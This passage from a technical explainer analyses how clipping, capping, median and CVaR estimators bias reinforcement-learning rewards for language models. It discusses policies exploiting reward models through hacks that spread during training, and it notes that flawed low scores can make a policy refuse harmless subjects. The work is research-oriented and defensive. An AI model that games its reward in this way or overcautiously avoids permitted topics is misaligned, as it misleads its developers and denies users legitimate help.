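The last two terms are equal when B = √(vN/ℓ). For 1,000 values and δ = 0.001, the cut-off is about 11√v. For a group of eight responses it is only about √v, so the estimator would clip many ordinary scores too. The cut-off also depends on the point from which scores are measured. If scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 1, v is 401 measured from zero but only 1 measured from the mean, so a developer should centre the scores before clipping them.

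The median has a different bias because it estimates a different quantity. It has equal numbers of values on each side, whereas the mean has equal total distances to the values above and below it. Raising the highest score therefore raises the mean but not the median, and the two differ whenever the values on one side of the median are farther from it on average than those on the other. With pass/fail rewards, for example, a policy that passes 40% of the time has a mean reward of 0.4 and a median of 0. The median would stay at 0 while the policy's pass rate improved from 1% to 49%.

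More data does not close the gap between the median and the mean, but averaging in blocks before taking the median shrinks it. For an exponential reward with mean 1, the median is 0.31 below the mean. If the rewards are first averaged in blocks of ten, the median of those averages is only 0.03 below the mean.

### Error in the point of convergence

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model in small steps, each based on a gradient estimated from a sample. The model settles where these estimates average to zero. Clipping can move that point, as *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) explains. Individual gradients can be large even where the true gradient is zero, and after clipping they may no longer cancel.

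Clipping can bias a critic that learns a single number x, the average reward, by minimising ½(x − reward)². Suppose the reward is 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the remaining 1%, so its mean is 0. At x = 0, the gradient x − reward is −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in 1%, and these average to zero. If the algorithm clips each gradient at 9, the average at x = 0 becomes −0.9, which pushes x upwards until it settles at 0.91. With a cut-off of 50, it settles at 0.49. A formula from Suvorikova and colleagues gives the same values. They also prove that training converges to this shifted point when the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, so more samples do not remove the bias.

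Koloskova and colleagues measure the error by the length of the true gradient where training ends up. If the gradient noise has variance σ² and the cut-off is c, this length is at most of order min(σ, σ²/c) when the step size is small and training is long. They also construct problems in which clipping cannot improve on this order. For any cut-off up to 2σ, there is a problem where the true gradient has length at least σ/12 at every resting point. For any larger cut-off, there is one where the length is at least σ²/(6c).

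The error disappears if the noise is symmetric, because the clipped parts of the two tails cancel. It also disappears if the noise has a maximum size and the cut-off is above it, because the algorithm eventually stops clipping. Partial symmetry helps less. *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise* (2024) guarantees convergence only to the neighbourhood of a solution when part of the noise is asymmetric. For a convex problem whose noise has a finite moment of order 1.5, the general guarantee in *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (He, 2025) requires eight times as many samples to halve the error, but about five times as many are enough if the tails are nearly symmetric.

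Reward hacking produces the unfavourable case because nearly all its large errors are in the same direction. Koloskova and colleagues show that if the algorithm clips each response's gradient separately, a larger batch reduces the random noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Clipping the average gradient of a large batch causes less bias, but it no longer limits how much one response can contribute.

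Choosing a higher cut-off for longer runs avoids this permanent error. The streaming algorithm of Tsai and colleagues sets the cut-off in proportion to √N, where N is the planned number of samples, and keeps it fixed throughout the run. Suvorikova and colleagues also use one cut-off per run, in a linear model where the algorithm clips only the noise and not the true gradient. If the noise has a finite third moment, setting the cut-off to N raised to a power between 0.25 and 0.5 makes the bias negligible as N grows. This result is a theoretical benchmark, because real training software has only the sum of the gradient and its noise and can't clip the noise separately.

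The click-prediction experiment by Suvorikova and colleagues shows that clipping with a cut-off chosen in short runs can do worse than no clipping in long ones. They used 12.4 million records of which items a website had displayed and whether users clicked, and trained a model to predict clicks under a different, random display policy. They weighted each record to correct for the difference between the policies, and the largest weight was 12,500. They chose a cut-off of 5 on separate validation runs, then measured the 95th percentile of the error across new runs. At the training length used to choose the cut-off, this error was 0.63 times as large with clipping as without it. The ratio was 0.79 after 4.2 million samples and 1.89 after 33.6 million.

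Clipping can also make the final result noisier, even when it leaves the target unchanged. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that any fixed cut-off increases the variance of the averaged solution in a simple one-dimensional problem with Gaussian noise. If the noise instead follows a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a very low cut-off reduces that variance from 3 to about 1.85. The benefit therefore depends on a heavy tail, and samples of ordinary responses scored by open reward models mostly give no evidence of one.

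### When a cut-off reverses a ranking

A biased estimate does no harm if it is wrong by the same amount for every policy, but it becomes dangerous when the policies have different tails. Suppose policy A gives confident medical advice that usually earns 1 point, but one response in 1,000 is disastrous and earns −1,000. Policy B gives cautious advice that always earns 0.5. Policy C usually earns nothing, but one response in 1,000 is a breakthrough that earns 1,000. Suppose also that the reward model scores all these responses correctly.

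| Rule for comparing policies | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | C |
| Mean after clipping at −5 and 5 | 0.994 | 0.5 | 0.005 | A |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Mean after capping only the top, at 5 | −0.001 | 0.5 | 0.005 | B |
| Mean of the worst 1% of responses | −99.1 | 0.5 | 0 | B |

Clipping on both sides ranks the worst policy as the best, because a disaster counts as a loss of 5 points instead of 1,000. To rank policy A below policy B, the lower limit would have to be below −499. The earlier bound on the bias, v/(4B), gives nearly the same figure. The second moment v of A's reward is about 1,001, so the bound is smaller than the true gap of 0.501 only if the clipping threshold B exceeds about 499.5.

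This reversal is consistent with the guarantees for robust estimators. A's reward has a standard deviation of about 32, so with 1,000 responses and δ = 0.001, median-of-means guarantees only that its estimate is within about 15 points of the true mean, which is far too imprecise to separate A from B. Catoni's estimator would need about 61,000 responses to rank them correctly with 99.9% confidence. At that sample size it limits only values more than about 2,000 points from its centre, so the disasters count at nearly full weight. The danger comes from fixing a low cut-off or trusting a robust estimate based on too few responses.

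Training on clipped rewards still discourages disasters. After clipping, an ordinary response from A scores 6 points higher than a disaster, so at β = 1 the KL-penalised optimum cuts the disaster's odds by a factor of about 400 relative to the reference policy. The reversal matters when the policy cannot separate the disaster from the ordinary gain. If the same confident manner produces both, training on clipped rewards favours that manner over caution.

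In the opposite case, policy C, clipping reduces the mean from 1 to 0.005, so policy B, which always earns 0.5, looks a hundred times as good. Preferring B would be a serious mistake in work where one success is worth many failures, such as searching for a proof or a new drug. But if C's high scores came from a hack with no true value, preferring B would be right, and we cannot tell from the scores alone which is the case.

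Kwa and colleagues use stock trading to illustrate the same problem. Profits are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses. Clipping would therefore introduce an error into a reward that had been correct. They see less risk in Atari games, where researchers have long clipped each change in score to the range from −1 to 1, because the raw score is not necessarily what the designers want the agent to maximise.

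### Capping only the upper tail

A developer can avoid hiding disasters by capping only high scores. In the table, with an upper cap of 5, A keeps its true mean of −0.001 and ranks below B.

One reason to treat the two tails differently is that training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so errors in the upper tail come to matter more and those in the lower tail less. An upper cap alone is also enough to rule out catastrophic Goodhart. The log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues is a smooth version of such a cap. PAR's sigmoid is bounded on both sides, so training hardly distinguishes a poor answer from a disastrous one. A response 5 points below the reference earns 0.007, and one 20 points below earns almost exactly 0.

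Leaving the lower tail unbounded also has drawbacks, because very low scores can destabilise the critic and outweigh the other differences within a group. These scores may also be artefacts, like the negative advantages that Garg and colleagues attributed to an overestimating critic, so a developer has to find their source before deciding to keep them.

A false low score can also do lasting damage. Suppose a reward model gives −1,000 to any answer that mentions a certain medicine, including correct answers. The policy stops mentioning it, so training produces no more examples that could reveal the mistake. A developer has many chances to notice errors in the upper tail, because the policy keeps producing overrated responses. An upper cap therefore favours caution, and a reward model that often scores good answers too low could make the policy refuse or avoid harmless subjects.

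The upper cap does not help policy C, because it limits the reward for the policy's rare successes just as it does for hacks. It also does not stop a hack that earns an ordinary score.

### Reviewing extreme scores instead of discarding them

Human review can supply evidence that the scores lack. A developer could give extreme responses no weight in the current update, have people examine them, and return the genuine ones to training with a corrected score.

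Reviewers would not have to read every extreme response to correct an estimated mean. If they check a random sample,

mean reward = (share of ordinary responses × their mean score) + (share of extreme responses × mean reviewed value).

In 100,000 responses from policy A, about 100 score −1,000. If reviewers examine 20 of these and confirm them all, the second term is −1 and the estimated mean is −0.001. If half are false alarms that deserved 1 point, the estimate rises to about 0.4995, nearly equal to B's. The formula assumes that the ordinary scores are right. With only 20 reviews, the estimate is also imprecise, because each additional false alarm in the sample would raise it by 0.05.

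The same procedure can separate a breakthrough from a hack only if reviewers can tell them apart. Reviewers can easily recognise gibberish, but they may share the reward model's preference for long or flattering answers, because the model learned that preference from human comparisons. Once a hack becomes common, it no longer stands out from the rest of the batch, so the developer also has to keep the review threshold fixed or compare scores with those of the reference policy.

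### Raising the cut-off as the reward model improves

How high the cut-off should be depends on how often extreme scores are false. Suppose a share ε of responses has a true value of zero but receives scores at or above the cap B. These responses raise the capped mean by εB, while capping genuine values can bias it by up to v/(4B). The sum of the two errors is smallest when

B = ½√(v/ε),

and its value there is √(vε). With v = 1 and 1% false scores, the best cut-off is 5 and the combined limit is 0.1. If a better reward model reduces the share of false scores to 0.01%, the cut-off can rise to 50 and the limit falls to 0.01. A hundredfold reduction in false scores thus justifies a tenfold increase in the cut-off.

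The best cut-off depends on how common hacks are among the current policy's responses, and training can raise that share quickly. If a hack spreads from 0.01% to 1% of responses, the best cut-off falls from 50 back to 5, even though the reward model has not changed. A schedule that automatically raises the cut-off during training could therefore loosen the limit just as hacks become common. It would be safer to raise the cut-off only after fresh checks of high-scoring responses.

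### Robust and risk-averse training

Risk-averse training gives more weight to bad outcomes, whereas a two-sided robust estimator gives less weight to extreme outcomes, good or bad. Risk-averse training usually maximizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share α of responses. For policy A, the worst 1% of responses contains one disaster for every nine ordinary responses, so its CVaR at α = 1% is −99.1.

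Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α(U) = max over η of { η − E[max(0, η − U)]/α }.

The best value of η is the score that separates the lowest-scoring fraction α of responses from the rest. A response that scores above η contributes exactly η, so risk-averse training also caps high scores, and an enormous undeserved score earns no more than any other score above η. A response that scores below η contributes η minus 1/α points for every point of shortfall, which is 10 points if α is 0.1.

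This cap changes with the policy. At α = 0.1, if a hack spreads to more than 90% of responses, η rises to the hack's score, and training then penalises honest responses that score below it. Before that point, training still favours the hack over responses that score below η, but not over honest responses that score above it.

CVaR also differs from pessimistic ensemble rules, such as taking the lowest of several reward models' scores. Those rules lower a response's score when the models' scores for it differ. CVaR leaves each score unchanged and focuses on the lowest-scoring responses. It therefore does nothing about a harmful response that the reward model scores highly, and it multiplies the effect of a response that the model wrongly scores very low.

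Experiments with language models show that risk-averse training can improve bad outcomes. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Their algorithm first updates on whole batches, so that the policy has enough successes to learn from, and then gradually restricts the updates to the lowest-scoring responses. On the most negative prompts, the sentiment score averaged −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary training and −2.61 for the original model. The results varied considerably over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 for risk-averse training and 0.37 for ordinary training. The risk-averse model was also slightly worse at predicting a fixed set of positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 against 44.3. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion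 parameters, a single run of each method scored −1.11 with risk-averse training and −1.51 with ordinary training on the most negative prompts.

These results concern difficult prompts more than rare disasters. Chaudhary and colleagues pick the lowest scores from a batch that mixes prompts, which is reasonable for a sentiment classifier that scores all prompts on the same scale. A typical reward model has a different offset for each prompt. If one prompt's responses score between 10 and 12 and another's between 3 and 5, the algorithm would train only on the second prompt, even if its responses were excellent.

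Liu and colleagues avoid that problem by defining the objective separately for each prompt. They trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on a safety task and on film reviews, and averaged the results over five runs. The table, in which higher scores are better, compares training on the worst 10% of responses with training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training.

| Training objective | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
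|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of responses | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% of responses | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, concentrating on the worst responses improved both measures, so it did no visible harm to ordinary responses. On film reviews, it improved the worst fifth but lowered the broader average. The standard deviations for film reviews were about 0.25, so the drop in the average could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that accepts α as an input, and it performed nearly as well as models trained for one level of risk. A developer can therefore choose more caution for medical questions than for fiction without retraining the model.

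The scores in the table come from the same reward models that guided training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement and that a policy may exploit them. They used a separate language model as a judge in some comparisons, but not to compare the two policies in the table directly. The experiments therefore show that training can raise a policy's lowest proxy rewards, but not whether its worst responses became less harmful by the same amount.
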